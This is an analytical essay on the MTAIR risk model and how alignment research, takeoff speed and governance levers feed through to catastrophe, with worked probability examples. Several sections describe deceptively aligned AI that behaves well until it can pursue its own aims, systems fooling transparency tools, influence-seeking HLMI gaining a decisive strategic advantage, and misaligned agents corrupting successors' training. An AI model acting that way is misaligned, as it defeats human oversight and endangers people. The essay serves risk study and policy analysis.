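Only some of these are about making a particular alignment method work. Others work by affecting people's concern or a profession's habits, and transparency could have those effects without "succeeding" in the way the IDA module requires. Even the technical benefits mostly come from improving other methods. Hubinger's list includes transparency tools paired with reinforcement learning, narrow reward modelling and debate. The team concluded that its "largely separate paths to impact for each agenda" didn't suit this kind of research.

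An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Suppose IDA has a 40% chance of solving its part of the problem, and the resulting system then has a 30% chance of being inner aligned. Transparency tools would raise the 30% to 60%, but they can't align anything without IDA.

| What the funder supports | Chance of an aligned HLMI |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| Transparency only | 0% |
| IDA only | 12% |
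| Both | 24% |

Funding transparency research raises the chance of success by 12 percentage points, but only if the funder also supports IDA. Separate paths can't represent this dependence, because they give each agenda its own chance of success regardless of the others. A decision node for research funding would therefore need combinations of agendas as its options.

In the meantime, the team put some transparency nodes in the module on mesa-optimisation, which covers AI systems that develop goals of their own. The nodes represent inspection that detects a deceptive system and training that avoids producing one. This placement was sensible because transparency has its clearest role in addressing deception, but it left out most of transparency's other benefits.

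The model also left out most of the arguments against transparency. The team identified four possible cruxes. Transparency tools might make too little progress on the hard problem of what it means to understand a system, since a deceptive system could learn to fool the tools. They might make flaws harder to find and so do net harm. They might not scale to HLMI, either because understanding a huge model would take too much labour or because a very capable system would think in terms that are too alien. And tools made for one kind of system might not work on another, a worry Olah had raised about moving from vision models to language models. The team noted that an overseer amplified by AI might address the scaling problem by doing the work in place of humans. Transparency and amplification would then depend on each other, which is difficult to represent in a diagram that allows no loops.

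### Partial success

A success node that is either true or false can't represent partial success. For example, IDA research might fail to reach its goal but still produce useful insights or help another agenda. The team raised this possibility but didn't know how researchers in the field thought about it or how to model it.

This can reverse the ranking of two options. According to the National Academies' *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase One)* (2005), a panel that assessed US government research on lighting counted only the best result at each point in its decision tree and left out the benefits of partial success. It therefore calculated a larger benefit for the smaller of two budgets, although the larger programme would presumably have achieved the smaller one's results along the way.

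A funder who ignores partial success could choose the wrong AI safety programme. Suppose a modest programme has a 60% chance of a result worth 10 units, and an ambitious one has a 20% chance of a result worth 25. If the funder counts only full success, the modest programme has an expected value of 6 units and the ambitious one 5. But if the ambitious programme also produces the 10-unit result in half of the cases where it misses its main goal, its expected value is 9 units.

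### What the team asked researchers to explain

The team thought safety researchers could clear up many of its uncertainties by describing their agendas better. It wanted to know what success would look like for each agenda, how that success would reduce risk, and what kind of AI progress the agenda assumed. It also wanted to know how long the work would take, how much that depended on funding, and what effects the work would have if it didn't fully succeed, including any help it gave to AI capabilities or to other agendas.

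As an example of what it wanted, the team described an imaginary agenda aimed at deceptively aligned HLMI, which would behave well as long as that served its own aims. The agenda would work best if HLMI arrived 10 to 30 years later. It depended on someone else solving outer alignment, and the expected performance of the resulting system was within 20% of an unaligned system's. With current resources, the agenda had a 5% chance of producing a viable procedure within five years and a 10% chance within 20 years. With additional resources, the chances rose to 20% and 30%.

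Only one reader, Steven Byrnes, replied with an agenda in this form. He described research on "brain-like AGI", meaning AI that uses learning algorithms like those in the human brain. The agenda would be useful mainly if human intelligence comes mostly from understandable learning algorithms, if people eventually work out those algorithms and use them to build HLMI, and if nobody builds HLMI some other way first. Byrnes hoped either to find a way to set such a system's motivations reliably or to show that none exists. In the second case, people could at least discourage work on brain-like AI or encourage alternatives.

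This would have been hard to fit into MTAIR. The model could handle the conditions, since it already has several routes to HLMI. But showing that alignment is impossible would count as failure in a module like the one for IDA, although Byrnes considered it one of two good outcomes. This finding would reduce risk only if somebody acted on it, so the model would also need a later decision about which kind of AI to build.

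The reply also gave no probabilities. Byrnes said that the number of years mattered less than whether researchers ended up with brain-like algorithms. In *All of Ben Cottier's Comments + Replies*, Cottier accepted that years are often not the most useful way to think about research timelines. He added that an agenda doesn't have to rest on the most likely assumptions, because there may be enough resources to support several approaches. When Cottier asked what motivated the work, Byrnes cited relative probabilities and neglectedness, not a belief that brain-like AI would be easier to align. A funder could use these points, but MTAIR's IDA module uses dates and doesn't account for how many other people already work on an agenda.

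### Agendas left out, and how the menu aged

The team said there were other agendas and strategies it hadn't yet modelled, some of them harder to model because few people had written clearly about what success would look like. It didn't model debate or microscope AI, which are both on Hubinger's list along with versions of amplification. In debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. In microscope AI, people learn from a model by inspecting it and don't let it act.

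MTAIR also barely covered research that nobody had proposed yet. The team recognised that new insights or a change in how people build AI could lead to new approaches as HLMI came closer, but it concentrated on existing agendas because it could model them more concretely. This made its list of agendas likely to go out of date, and it soon did. In the 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, a reviewer signing as Gavin wrote that the live agendas had "changed completely" in five years.

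The agendas have fared differently since they were modelled. MIRI announced in early 2024 that it would put policy and communications ahead of technical research, which left HRAD without its main sponsor. IDA made uneven progress. According to *AI Alignment*, Google DeepMind's Gato showed that one model could learn the skills of many expert systems, so current methods could do the distillation. But Gato had no safe way to amplify or distil while preserving alignment, which IDA needs for safety. Transparency, which had no module of its own in MTAIR, did better. A 2025 index of technical safety work by Arb Research lists interpretability among a developer's safety teams.

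Later lists also divide the field differently. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) organises research priorities largely by what developers and others need to do, such as specifying what a system is for, building it, verifying that it works, monitoring AI systems and the wider AI ecosystem, and making society more resilient. Updating MTAIR from this list would take more than renaming the green modules, because monitoring and resilience are useful after a system is running, whereas HRAD and the synthesized utility function were ways of aligning HLMI before it existed.

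### The Investment node

The clearest sign of a policy decision in the research part of MTAIR is a green node called Investment at the top of the diagram. *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, a case study of the project by Lumina, which makes the Analytica software, describes the node as representing "the decision on what kind of research to fund" to prevent catastrophe and produce an aligned HLMI.

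The MTAIR team's own language was less definite. Its introduction didn't list decision nodes among the main node types, and in the IDA module, "Investment effect" is simply one of the things that determine when the research will be ready. Lumina may well have been right about what the team intended, but the node still lacked most of what the four-part test requires of a lever.

| Requirement | Investment | Success nodes, such as "IDA research successful" |
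|---|---|---|
| A named actor | Presumably a funder, but not a named one | None, since nobody can simply choose success |
| A list of options | "What kind of research", with no list of agendas or budgets | Success and failure, which are outcomes |
| A stated effect | Research may be ready sooner, by an unstated amount | Alignment or corrigibility becomes more likely, by an unstated amount |
| A cost or value | None given | None given |

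The options matter most for choosing among agendas. If Investment were a total budget that sped up every agenda, a user could ask whether to spend more on safety research but not whether to spend it on IDA or HRAD. Comparing agendas would require the node to divide the budget among them, and each agenda would need its own estimate of what extra money would achieve. The effect of extra money was one of the things the team had asked researchers to explain.

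The imaginary agenda shows why such estimates would be useful. If HLMI is equally likely to arrive just after five years or just after 20, the agenda has a 7.5% chance of producing its procedure in time with current resources (the average of 5% and 10%). Additional resources raise that chance to 25%, a gain of 17.5 percentage points. A funder would still need to know what those resources cost, but the template has only a placeholder for them.

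For this part of the model, the 2022 report *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* has the more modest aim of understanding "whether and how research could be useful in enabling safer systems". The success nodes are better suited to that question than to a funding decision. A user could set "IDA research successful" to true, then to false, and compare the chances of catastrophe. If the arrows from that node were causal, the difference would show how much success was worth, and so the most anyone should pay for it.

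## From research success to catastrophe: how the effects were connected

In MTAIR, the value of a research agenda's success depends on the arrows between its success node and the catastrophes at the other end of the diagram. The team didn't model catastrophe itself in detail because it could happen in so many ways. The diagram ends at points of no return, states from which an existential catastrophe is very likely.

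### From the agendas to an aligned HLMI

The node "IDA research successful" feeds the Incorrigibility module. The team reasoned that an HLMI whose intentions match its overseer's will also accept the overseer's corrections. Incorrigibility then feeds "Correct course as we go", the module for fixing HLMI's faults as they appear.

HRAD and the synthesized utility function instead feed "HLMI aligned ahead of time". Because these agendas don't rely on anyone catching problems later, the team treated research success as the main influence on this outcome and expected the speed of progress after HLMI to matter less than it does for course correction.

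Incorrigibility also has an input from the module on mesa-optimisation, where four things have to go wrong together:

- HLMI contains a learned system with a goal of its own;
- that goal matches the training objective during training but not elsewhere;
- the mismatch is serious enough to make HLMI incorrigible;
- the overseers fail to stop its deployment.

For example, developers might train a system to find the way out of mazes in which every door, including the exit, is red. The system could learn to look for red doors instead of exits. It would do well in training, but in a maze with a green exit it would competently search for red doors.

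This input partly makes up for the IDA module's lack of an inner alignment condition. The team described what each input does but gave no rule for combining them. A user who sets "IDA research successful" to true needs to know whether an inner alignment failure overrides it.

The mesa-optimisation module also represents research with "reduction factors", numbers that scale a danger down. They cover work on transparency, on goals that hold up outside training, and on systems that don't plan beyond their current task. The team noted that the transparency factor could be below 1, which would mean the tools did net harm. Reduction factors can represent partial success and harm, which the success nodes for IDA and HRAD can't.

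### Correcting course after HLMI arrives

If HLMI is corrigible, the team expected that people could deal with dangerous behaviour as it arose. HLMI might be corrigible because an agenda succeeded, or "by default", without special effort. If it is incorrigible, people may still manage to correct it, depending on whether they notice the problem and how long they have to respond.

Deceptive alignment makes problems harder to notice. The team compared a deceptively aligned system to an employee on a trial period who works hard to get a permanent job and then does as little as possible. Nothing in the employee's behaviour during the trial reveals this plan. Influence-seeking behaviour, a tendency to gain resources or become better at manipulating people, also makes people less likely to notice problems in time.

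The time available depends on how fast AI progresses. The team's post *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* defines takeoff speed as how fast the world economy grows once HLMI is a mature technology, and a discontinuity as a very large, sudden jump in capabilities compared with the previous trend. Emulating a human brain might produce a discontinuity, because an emulation that is 99% complete presumably has far less than 99% of the finished version's abilities.

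The post also shows how the model represents three well-known views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, expects a discontinuity, explosive growth and a world where one or a few systems hold most of the capability. Paul Christiano, who proposed IDA, also expects growth to become explosive, but without a discontinuity. He expects some economic doublings to take about a year, and many systems to be comparably powerful. The economist Robin Hanson also expects many systems, but he expects a new economic doubling time of weeks to months rather than explosive growth.

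Under Yudkowsky's view, the model leaves little time to correct anything, so research that works ahead of time becomes relatively more valuable. Christiano's view leaves more time for correction.

The arrow from the date of HLMI to the number of breakthroughs remaining would mislead anyone who used it to judge a policy. If HLMI arrives soon, few breakthroughs were probably needed, so the model uses the date to estimate how many remain. Fewer breakthroughs make a sudden jump more likely, because each one is a larger share of the remaining work. This reasoning is fine for forecasting, though the team acknowledged that it can feel backwards. But if a user sets a later date to represent a government-imposed delay, the model would then show more breakthroughs remaining and a lower chance of a jump, although the delay had changed neither.

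### Letting early HLMI do the safety research

People could also correct course if AI systems at or near the level of HLMI advanced safety faster than capabilities. The team thought this more likely if early HLMI imitated humans or emulated human brains, or if AI could work on the remaining safety problems automatically. In the model, whether safety research reaches that stage depends on foundational research and the synthesized utility function. These agendas can therefore help even if they don't align HLMI ahead of time, and a user who counted only that direct effect would undervalue them.

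The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI that accelerates AI research would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. In particular, he suggests that capabilities may advance faster than technical safety work.

The systems doing the research might also be untrustworthy. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that companies could hand parts of their AI research to misaligned agents, which could then influence training to make more capable successors misaligned too. It calls this a "misalignment cycle" and adds that evaluators increasingly struggle to tell misaligned agents from aligned ones. The team's account of automated safety research does not require the AIs doing the research to be aligned. If it did, early alignment work would have the additional benefit of determining whether people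 could safely hand over the rest.

### The three conditions for Misaligned HLMI

Misaligned HLMI, the node where the two routes meet, is true only if three things hold:

Misaligned HLMI ⇔ (HLMI exists) ∧ (people cannot correct course) ∧ (nobody aligned HLMI ahead of time)

The deadline for aligning HLMI ahead of time is the arrival of HLMI or some earlier point of no return, if there is one.

Misalignment requires all the conditions to hold, so success on either route prevents it. The routes are therefore partial substitutes, and each matters less if the other is likely to work. For example, if HRAD were certain to succeed, IDA would have no effect on this node.

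### Catastrophe through a decisive strategic advantage

In MTAIR, misaligned HLMI leads to catastrophe only if further conditions are met. For Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI, one of the model's two final outcomes, the leading project must also gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). A project is the HLMI and any people who can direct it, such as a company team, a state laboratory or a military. Several projects can form a coalition.

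Unless governing systems stop it, a project can gain the potential for DSA in three ways. Several HLMIs can form a coalition, the first HLMI can take the advantage before it has any competitors, or one of many HLMIs can overtake the rest. Faster growth after HLMI makes DSA by a single HLMI more likely because it widens the leader's advantage, and other projects may give up or be absorbed.

The team was very unsure how large a lead DSA requires. As an upper bound, it used the lead a project would need to produce more than half of the world's economic output through growth alone. Suppose a project has 1% of the world economy when it reaches HLMI, and the rest of the world's output stays constant. The project has to grow 99-fold to match everyone else combined, which takes about 6.6 doublings. A lead of seven months is enough if its output doubles every month, but it needs more than six and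 a half years if its output doubles every year.

DSA could require much less than this. The team pointed out that Hitler took over Germany mostly by manipulating its political system, without first becoming responsible for half of its economy. An HLMI that was good at manipulation might not need economic dominance either.

A project that can achieve DSA also has to pursue it. In the model this happens if the HLMI seeks influence, or if the HLMI is aligned with the people on the project and they direct it to take over. The full condition is:

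Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI ⇔ (the project can achieve DSA) ∧ (it pursues DSA) ∧ (the HLMI is misaligned ∨ the people are ill-intentioned)

The symbol ∨ means "or". "Ill-intentioned" describes people whose aims are so far from those of humanity, or from morality, that they would cause an existential catastrophe once they had the power.

Whether HLMI seeks influence depends partly on instrumental convergence, the thesis that capable agents with very different goals will pursue many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider the objection that seizing extreme power takes great effort and that more specialised methods may serve most goals better. They reply that a far superior system might need little effort to take power and could do so while also using those methods. But they accept that some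 misaligned systems might be less inclined to seek power, for example if their goals were limited in time and scope.

A misaligned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that doesn't seek influence won't pursue a decisive strategic advantage on its own account. In MTAIR, research could produce such a system in one way, by preventing deceptive alignment. Deceptive alignment feeds into the modules for both influence-seeking and course correction, so preventing it can reduce the risk even when HLMI remains misaligned.

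### Loss of Control and its three forms

Loss of Control, the other final outcome, covers existential catastrophes in which nobody achieves DSA. The harm comes from a wider population of HLMIs, or from how people use them. Humanity could go extinct or end up in a very bad state it can't escape.

In a slow-rolling catastrophe, many HLMIs optimize metrics that only approximate what people want. For example, companies run by AI might keep raising production and profit while people lose the ability to redirect the economy towards anything else.

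In a correlated automation failure, misaligned HLMIs start seeking influence and collectively take power from humans. They may keep competing with each other afterwards.

Extreme Moloch is named after an essay that uses an ancient god as an image of destructive competition. In this scenario, HLMI helps people and groups get what they want, but competition between them destroys most of what they value. For example, two states with perfectly obedient HLMIs could spend almost all their resources on an arms race that neither dares to leave.

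| Outcome | Does it need DSA? | Does it need technically misaligned HLMI? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI | Yes | Yes, unless ill-intentioned people direct the project | The project pursues DSA |
| Slow-rolling catastrophe | No | Yes | Society depends on AI, and the HLMIs' measures diverge far enough from what people want |
| Correlated automation failure | No | Yes | Society depends on AI, and the HLMIs seek influence |
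| Extreme Moloch | No | No | Extreme competition destroys things of value |

Society's dependence on AI matters because people who could manage without HLMI might be able to switch it off or recover from a collapse. The team expected dependence to be more likely if there were strong incentives to remove humans from decision-making and if the economy grew faster after HLMI.

### What alignment research can't reach

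Successful alignment research would reduce the risk of slow-rolling catastrophe, correlated automation failure and takeover by a misaligned HLMI. It would do nothing about Extreme Moloch, which comes from conflicts between people or from human irrationality, so a funder who used MTAIR to choose only among alignment agendas would not address that outcome.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) suggests that alignment research leaves out more than this. It describes people losing influence because machines become more competitive at nearly everything people do, from work and decision-making to companionship. This can happen without any AI seeking power, and the paper concludes that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to prevent it. The closest match in MTAIR is a slow-rolling catastrophe, but that requires misaligned HLMI. If *Gradual Disempowerment* is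 right, the model overstates how much alignment research does to prevent gradual failures.

Alignment also leaves open the path in which ill-intentioned people direct an aligned system, and could make that path more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an aligned AGI would be a much better tool for someone trying to set up a dictatorship than a misaligned one, which they couldn't rely on to carry out a long plan. MTAIR represents this path with the condition that an HLMI aligned with a project's members pursues DSA if they tell it to.

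However, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that alignment doesn't have to increase misuse. Developers could align a system with everybody's interests instead of a small group's, or find techniques that make takeover unlikely without making the system fully obedient. But alignment comes in degrees, and a partly aligned system might obey well enough to help with a catastrophic attack while still posing much of the original takeover risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by ordinary users as well as by designers, whereas MTAIR's path covers only misuse by people who direct the leading project or coalition.

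### A worked example

A simplified calculation shows how a grant's effect passes through the model. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that HLMI is certain to arrive and that all the inputs are independent.

Suppose a grant raises the chance that IDA research wins its race against HLMI from 40% to 50%. Suppose also that IDA has a 50% chance of being competitive, with the three competitiveness conditions treated as one, and a 60% chance of meeting the outer alignment condition. IDA's chance of success then rises from 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12% to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 15%.

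HLMI also has a 30% chance of being corrigible by default. It is not corrigible only if IDA fails and it isn't corrigible by default, so the chance that it is corrigible is 38.4% without the grant (1 − 0.88 × 0.7) and 40.5% with it (1 − 0.85 × 0.7).

Course correction works 70% of the time if HLMI is corrigible and 20% of the time if it isn't. Alignment ahead of time has a 10% chance of success. Without the grant:

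P(course correction works) = 0.384 × 0.7 + 0.616 × 0.2 = 39.2%

P(Misaligned HLMI) = (1 − 0.392) × (1 − 0.1) = 54.7%

For the final step, suppose the leading project has a fixed 30% chance of achieving DSA and its people have a 10% chance of being ill-intentioned. Catastrophe follows if the project achieves DSA and either the HLMI is misaligned or it is aligned with ill-intentioned people:

P(catastrophe through DSA) = 0.3 × (0.547 + 0.453 × 0.1) = 17.8%

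| | Without the grant | With the grant | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDA research wins the race | 40% | 50% | +10 |
| IDA succeeds | 12% | 15% | +3 |
| HLMI is corrigible | 38.4% | 40.5% | +2.1 |
| Course correction works | 39.2% | 40.3% | +1.05 |
| Misaligned HLMI | 54.7% | 53.8% | −0.95 |
| Catastrophe through DSA | 17.8% | 17.5% | −0.26 |

A 10-point improvement in the race has become a reduction of about a quarter of a point in the risk of catastrophe. The effect shrinks at every step because some futures turn out the same way with or without the improvement:

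- Winning the race makes a difference only in the 30% of cases where IDA is also competitive and outer aligned.
- IDA's success changes corrigibility only in the 70% of cases where HLMI wouldn't be corrigible anyway.
- Corrigibility raises the chance of correcting course by only 50 points, from 20% to 70%.
- Correcting course prevents misalignment only in the 90% of cases where nobody aligned HLMI ahead of time.
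- Preventing misalignment prevents catastrophe only if the project achieves DSA (30%) and its people aren't ill-intentioned (90%).

Multiplying these together gives 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.026. Each point gained in the race therefore cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.026 points.

Even a small reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe, here about 1 in 400, can justify a large grant. But a funder who looked only at the 10-point improvement would overestimate the benefit by a factor of almost 40.

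The grant cuts the risk from misaligned HLMI by 0.28 points but also raises the risk from ill-intentioned people with an aligned HLMI by 0.03 points. If the people on the project had a 50% chance of being ill-intentioned, the grant would lose half its benefit.

The calculation leaves out Loss of Control, which can happen in the 70% of futures without DSA. If half of the futures with misaligned HLMI and no DSA ended in a slow-rolling catastrophe or a correlated automation failure, the grant would prevent another 0.33 points of risk, more than it prevents through DSA. A funder who considered only takeover would then miss most of the benefit.

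### Correlated inputs and partial success

The inputs are unlikely to be independent, although it is convenient to assume that they are. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this assumption can matter. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time have a one in ten billion chance of all failing together if their failures are independent, but a 10% chance if they always fail together.

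In an analysis they describe as exploratory, Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail. Six of the techniques, including IDA, could fail if AI systems generalised from their alignment training in dangerous ways. Dung and Mai knew of no leading AI system trained with IDA, and attributed this to the cost of having a person break down every task. The 50% chance of competitiveness in the example could therefore be too high.

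In MTAIR, a grant can be more or less valuable depending on which inputs are correlated. If IDA tends to be outer aligned in the same futures where it is competitive, winning the race is more likely to lead to full success. In the most favourable case, both conditions hold 50% of the time instead of 30%. But if IDA succeeds only in futures where HLMI would have been corrigible by default, its success does not change the outcome.

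A fast takeoff makes it harder to correct course and can make DSA more likely, so takeoff speed affects several steps at once. Suppose half of all futures have a fast takeoff, and the chance of DSA is 50% in those and 10% in the others. The average is still 30%. Suppose also that with a fast takeoff, course correction works 50% of the time if HLMI is corrigible and 10% if it isn't, while with a slow takeoff the figures are 90% and 30%. These average to the original 70% and 20%.

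Partial success adds another benefit. Suppose IDA research is ready in time but misses one of its other conditions, and it still raises the chance of correcting an incorrigible HLMI from 20% to 30%. The grant then helps in many of the futures the original calculation counted as failures.

| Change to the example | Risk of catastrophe through DSA without the grant | Reduction from the grant (percentage points) |
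|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 0.26 |
| IDA is competitive and outer aligned together as often as possible | 17.1% | 0.43 |
| IDA succeeds only where HLMI is corrigible by default | 18.8% | 0 |
| Takeoff speed affects both course correction and DSA | 20.0% | 0.22 |
| IDA research ready in time helps even if IDA fails | 17.3% | 0.37 |

When takeoff speeds are correlated, the risk is higher but the grant is worth less, because decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is concentrated in fast takeoffs, where corrigibility does less to help people correct course. Funders therefore can't assume that a research programme becomes more valuable whenever overall risk rises.

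An Analytica model could include these correlations by giving several nodes a common parent, and MTAIR already does this with takeoff speed. Modeling partial success would require adding new nodes or replacing the true-or-false success node with a measure of how far the research got.

### Yes-or-no logic, recovery and mixed worlds

The team admitted that its failure-mode logic was too binary. The outcomes are less separate than they look in the diagram, and their causes are less certain to produce them. Part of the difficulty was that researchers disagreed on how to distinguish one failure mode from another. They still disagree, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which describes the discussion of AI loss of control as "diverse and divided".

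The team also left out recovery from a temporary loss of control. Someone who expects people to regain control in a quarter of such cases would put the risk of permanent loss a quarter lower. The omission also means the model can't show the value of measures that make recovery more likely, such as keeping essential services able to run without AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises the related objection that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people hand over more and more decisions without ever challenging the systems that make them. If people are likely to push back, a model with no recovery will overestimate the risk.

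Finally, the team didn't consider worlds with both aligned and misaligned HLMIs. In such a world, aligned systems might help people contain the misaligned ones, or a single misaligned system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If five developers each have an independent 50% chance of building a misaligned HLMI, there is a 97% chance that at least one does, but only a 3% chance that all five do. A single yes-or-no node for Misaligned HLMI can't show which of these situations people face, or how much it would help to persuade one of the five developers to use IDA.

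## The governance levers: what was included and what was missing

Getting even one developer to adopt a safer method is a governance problem, because someone has to persuade, pay or compel that developer. The 2021 plan allowed for governance agendas among the green nodes, but the green modules the team built are all technical research programmes.

Elsewhere in MTAIR, governance appears only as uncertain quantities whose values no one in the model chooses. A user estimates the chance of a race to HLMI in the same way as the future price of hardware.

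| Node | What it represents | What it feeds | Whose choices lie behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race to HLMI | Companies or governments competing to build HLMI first | Budgets, algorithmic progress, secrecy, the fate of weaker projects | Developers, investors, governments |
| Large government project | A state effort on the scale of the Apollo programme | Budgets | A national government |
| Legal and social barriers | Objections to emulating human brains | Whether brain emulation leads to HLMI | Legislators, funders, the public |
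| Secrecy | Developers keeping major innovations to themselves | How many projects have HLMI | Developers |
| Loss of laggards | Leading projects eliminating or absorbing weaker ones | How many projects have HLMI | Leading projects |
| Governing systems | Institutions, laws, norms or other AI systems that could stop a project | Whether a project can gain DSA | Governments, rival projects |
| Lead time | How far the leading project is ahead | DSA through economic growth | Developers |
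| Incentive to take humans out of the loop | The gain from letting AI act without human approval | Society's dependence on AI | Employers, armed forces, regulators |
| Society's dependence on AI | Whether people could still switch AI off or recover from a collapse | Slow-rolling catastrophe, correlated automation failure | Very many people, none of them alone |

Most of these are what *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, calls strategic parameters: features of the world that determine what kind of governance problem people face. MTAIR has no equivalent of the review's separate part on the actors who could change things, the levers each actor holds, and how others might influence those actors.

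The list comes from the 2021 posts. The abstract of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* adds nothing to it, but the body of the 2022 report may describe further nodes. The diagram itself was hard for outsiders to check. One reader reported finding no legible image of the whole graph in the posts or the report's PDF.

### What a race changes

In MTAIR, the computing power available to an HLMI project is its budget divided by the price of computing. The budget starts in 2021 at the cost of the most expensive AI project by then. It may follow the steep recent trend for some years, then generally grows with the world economy. If companies race, it rises to a share of world output similar to that of technology firms' research budgets. A large government project would raise it to about 1% of the richest country's output, as with the Apollo and Manhattan projects. The team thought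 such a project particularly likely if major governments raced.

In the model, a race also speeds up algorithmic progress because developers invest more in it, so HLMI arrives earlier and there is less time for safety research. Racing developers are more likely to keep secrets, and leaders are more likely to eliminate or absorb laggards. As a result, fewer projects reach HLMI, and DSA becomes more likely.

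The MTAIR posts describe a race between developers as harming safety research by shortening the time available for it. They don't describe a link from the race to how careful developers are, such as how thoroughly they test their systems. This omission is surprising, because people who worry about races often worry that competitors will skimp on safety.

The model also has no way to cut budgets. The team considered cuts plausible, especially if investors lost interest in AI, but expected spending to recover before HLMI arrived. That assumption is reasonable for investors but not for a law or treaty that limits spending, which could last as long as governments enforced it.

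The model contains one example of law and public opinion holding back a technology. In the model, emulating a human brain requires suitable hardware and software, and its supporters must also overcome legal and social barriers. The team added this condition because many people find brain emulation ethically fraught or disturbing, which makes funding less likely. No other route to HLMI, including deep learning, has such a condition.

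Extending it to the other routes would let a user represent bans, but a ban on one route might achieve little. Suppose deep learning has a 50% chance of producing HLMI by 2040 and brain emulation has an independent 20% chance, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 60%. Banning brain emulation lowers this to 50%, and banning deep learning lowers it to 20%, if nobody moves money to the other route.

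### Stopping a project from taking over

In MTAIR, the governing systems node comes closest to representing government as a safeguard. A leading project can gain DSA only if governing systems fail to prevent it. However, the team defined governing systems broadly enough to include other HLMI projects, so the same condition covers both a competition authority and a rival company's AI.

A policy might affect only one of these governing systems. Suppose the law has a 20% chance of stopping the leading project and rivals have an independent 40% chance. Together they have a 52% chance of stopping it. A reform that doubled the law's chance to 40% would raise the total to 64%, a gain of 12 points rather than 20, because rivals would have stopped some of the same projects anyway. A user with a single number for all governing systems can't work this out inside the model.

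Preventing DSA also leaves misaligned HLMI in existence. Take the earlier worked example without the research grant, including the assumption that half of the futures with misaligned HLMI and no DSA end in a slow-rolling catastrophe or a correlated automation failure. Suppose better institutions cut the chance of DSA from 30% to 20%:

| Outcome | DSA at 30% | DSA at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe through DSA | 17.8% | 11.8% |
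| Slow-rolling catastrophe or correlated automation failure | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| Total | 36.9% | 33.7% |

The risk of takeover falls by about 6 percentage points, but total risk falls by only about 3. Judging the institutions by the takeover module alone would therefore overestimate their benefit by almost a factor of two.

Lead time matters because a project that stays ahead long enough can outgrow the rest of the world. The team proposed to estimate it from the typical lead times of large engineering projects and from how much of its lead a project would keep during takeoff. These are sensible starting points for a forecast, but governments can also change a developer's lead, for instance by restricting a rival's chips or failing to prevent the theft of a model. The posts describe no arrow for either.

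### Keeping people in the loop

Reducing society's dependence on AI is a more promising goal for governance because it could prevent some catastrophes even when HLMI is misaligned. This dependence partly reflects the incentive to take humans out of decision-making.

A law could require a person to approve certain decisions, such as cutting off a city's electricity. Companies would still have an incentive to automate those decisions, since approval takes time and money, but they would have less freedom to do so. The model would therefore need a separate arrow from the law to dependence. Representing the law as a reduced incentive would leave out the pressure on companies to evade it, or on one country to repeal it when another country's economy grew faster without it.

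### Never building HLMI

People could avoid Misaligned HLMI by aligning HLMI ahead of time, correcting its faults, or never building it. The team said the model did not capture the last possibility, which would apply "if humanity successfully coordinated to never build HLMI."

A ban on HLMI would have been easy to connect to the model. Misaligned HLMI already requires that HLMI exists, so a user could set that condition to false, and every catastrophe in the model would disappear, including those that alignment research can't prevent, such as extreme Moloch and deliberate misuse by a project's own members. But this result would be true by definition, so it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to attempt a ban.

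A government considering a treaty to ban HLMI would want to know how likely the treaty is to hold and what happens if it fails. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 36% without a treaty, and a treaty has a 10% chance of preventing HLMI permanently. If a failed treaty leaves the risk at 36%, signing one lowers the overall risk to 32.4%. But a failed treaty might leave development to secretive projects that take less care. If the risk after failure were 40%, the overall risk would stay at 36%, and if it were higher than 40%, the treaty would do harm.

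HLMI could bring large benefits, for example in medicine, but MTAIR also has no value node to count their loss if a policy prevented HLMI. Without one, a certain and permanent ban would rank above every other policy for anyone who thought the risk was above zero.

### A rule on remote access to chips

*Advanced AI governance* lists many kinds of proposal, including licensing, pauses and controls on the inputs to AI. Trying one measure of each broad kind on MTAIR is a good way to see how much of the model's structure a policy analyst could use.

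One control on inputs would be a rule restricting remote access (use over a network) to advanced AI chips in somebody else's data centre. Such a rule can limit a developer's computing power even if the developer never imports a chip.

The obvious place to add the rule is Hardware Progression, the module for the price of computing, but MTAIR calculates the computing power available to a single, generic HLMI project. If the rule made computing power 25% more expensive for the developers it restricts, the same budget would buy them 20% less. Entering that higher price in the model would delay HLMI everywhere, even if the world's leading developer was exempt and carried on as before.

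If the leader is exempt, the rule might mainly lengthen its lead. The project in the earlier example, which doubled its output every month, needed a lead of about 6.6 months to outgrow everyone else. If the rule extended its lead from five months to eight, the project would cross the model's threshold for economic takeover. Whether that would be a disaster depends on its HLMI and the people directing it.

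An analyst would therefore need separate computing budgets for restricted and unrestricted developers, with arrows from the rule to the restricted budget and from both budgets to lead time. The model should also have an arrow to Race to HLMI, although it is unclear whether the rule would ease or intensify the race. The restricted country might fall behind and give up, or its government might start a large project of its own. MTAIR has a node for such a project but no way to make it a response to another government's rule.

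### A power to block a release

A government with the power to block an AI system's release would act later, after a developer had built the system. This power could make one condition in MTAIR's mesa-optimisation module less likely, namely that overseers fail to stop the deployment of a system with a dangerous learned goal. MTAIR would need more arrows to show the power's effect on systems that are dangerous for other reasons, such as a badly chosen training objective.

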